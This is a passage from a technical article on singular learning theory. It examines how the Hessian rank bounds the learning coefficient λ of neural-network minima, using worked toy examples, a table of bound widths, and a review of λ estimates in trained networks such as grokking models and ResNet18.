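which is zero on the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. On the line, λ is ½. Near the origin the loss is close to the eighth power of the distance, so λ = 2/8 = ¼. But the origin is an isolated minimum, with no direction along which the loss stays at zero. Counting the dimensions of the set of minima would therefore suggest λ = 1 there and make the origin look more complex than the line, when it is less complex.

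The Hessian rank correctly orders the origin and the line by λ, so this example doesn't refute Bushnaq's proposal. The rank is 0 at the origin and 1 on the line, so the bounds put λ between 0 and ½ at the origin and between ½ and ¾ on the line. The example does contradict the assumption that each dimension missing from the set of minima adds ½ to λ.

In other examples, ordering minima by Hessian rank does give the wrong order for λ. The loss s⁴ + t⁴ + v⁴ has rank 0 and λ = ¾, while u², with two more parameters that don't affect the loss, has rank 1 and λ = ½. The bounds on λ overlap, so they don't determine which minimum has the larger λ.

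How useful the bounds are depends on their width, (d − r)/4. The table shows this for a network with a million parameters.

| Hessian rank r | Lower bound r/2 | Upper bound (d + r)/4 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990,000 | 495,000 | 497,500 | 2,500 |
| 900,000 | 450,000 | 475,000 | 25,000 |
| 500,000 | 250,000 | 375,000 | 125,000 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 275,000 | 225,000 |

Bushnaq's claim holds in the first two rows, where the rank fixes λ to within about 6%. In the last row, the upper bound is 5.5 times the lower bound. If one minimum has rank 100,000, a second minimum of the same network must have rank above 550,000 for the bounds to show that its λ is larger.

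Even a wide range can exclude half the parameter count, here 500,000, which the Bayesian information criterion uses. With rank 100,000, λ is at most 275,000. Knowing more about the loss can narrow the range further. If the residual term begins at sixth order, for example, the upper bound falls to 200,000. Bushnaq points out that higher derivatives take a lot of computation in large networks, so checking such a condition is hard.

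If only eigenvalues above a noise cut-off are counted, the lower bound still holds, because ignoring small positive eigenvalues only reduces the count, but the upper bound may not. If 100,000 eigenvalues lie above the cut-off and the other 900,000 are tiny but positive, λ is 500,000, far above the calculated upper bound of 275,000. At tolerances where the tiny eigenvalues have no effect, the volume may still shrink with an exponent inside the calculated range, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. For example, if the loss is u² + 0.001s² + s⁴, a cut-off between its two eigenvalues gives a rank of 1 and an upper bound of ¾, but the exponent at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is 0.88.

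Many zero eigenvalues don't always leave λ uncertain, either. In Lžičař's network for p = 5, 98% of the eigenvalues are zero at an exact fit, and the general bounds allow λ to be anything from 50 to 1,322. Yet λ is exactly half the rank, or 50, because the rank equals the network's total number of independent predictions, which is 100. Showing this requires knowing that total as well as the Hessian.

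### Estimates in trained networks

Cullen and colleagues tracked λ̂ through training in networks that learned addition modulo 53. Each network had 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs. These networks show grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but gives correct answers on new data only much later. Across 100 random seeds, λ̂ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new data improved.

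Cullen and colleagues also estimated the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. It rose and fell with λ̂ until the network had learned to generalise. After that, λ̂ continued to fall and then levelled off, while the trace began to rise. They interpret this as the network becoming simpler while the loss grows steeper in the directions that still matter.

The trace doesn't measure the gap between λ and half the rank. If two eigenvalues change from 1 and 1 to 3 and 0, the trace rises from 2 to 3 while the rank falls from 2 to 1. The late divergence could therefore occur even if λ equalled half the rank throughout.

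Cullen and colleagues also derive a formula for λ at a typical solution, K(3p − 1)/2 for K hidden units. This is half the number of independent ways the weights can change the network's quadratic function, so the formula assumes that λ equals half the rank. For p = 53 and 1,024 units it gives 80,896. But addition modulo 53 has only 53² inputs with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 output values. The Hessian rank at an exact fit can't exceed that number, so half the rank is at most about 74,400. For the formula to hold, the inputs would have to be varied enough to distinguish every quadratic function. In their experiments, they check that λ̂ grows linearly with p and with the number of hidden units, which is a weaker test than comparing λ̂ with the predicted value.

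For larger networks, Lau and colleagues rely on comparisons between estimates. When they trained ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. Without exact values, they couldn't calibrate the estimates, so they kept the sampling settings fixed within each comparison.

None of these experiments measures the gap between λ and half the Hessian rank in a trained network. Muta and Imaizumi report both λ̂ and the Hessian eigenvalues, but at constructed minima. Lžičař reports Hessian ranks for trained networks but no sampling estimates of λ. Cullen and colleagues report sampling estimates, but with the Hessian trace instead of its rank.

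It would be better to compare λ̂ with half of MacKay's effective dimension at the cut-off γ/(nβ), after a run long enough for the samples to spread out fully, than to subtract half a numerical rank from it. The subtraction wouldn't give a reliable measurement, because λ̂ and the rank can use different cut-offs. For a purely quadratic loss, λ̂ and half the effective dimension should agree to within sampling error, so a clear difference would show that higher-order terms matter at that scale.
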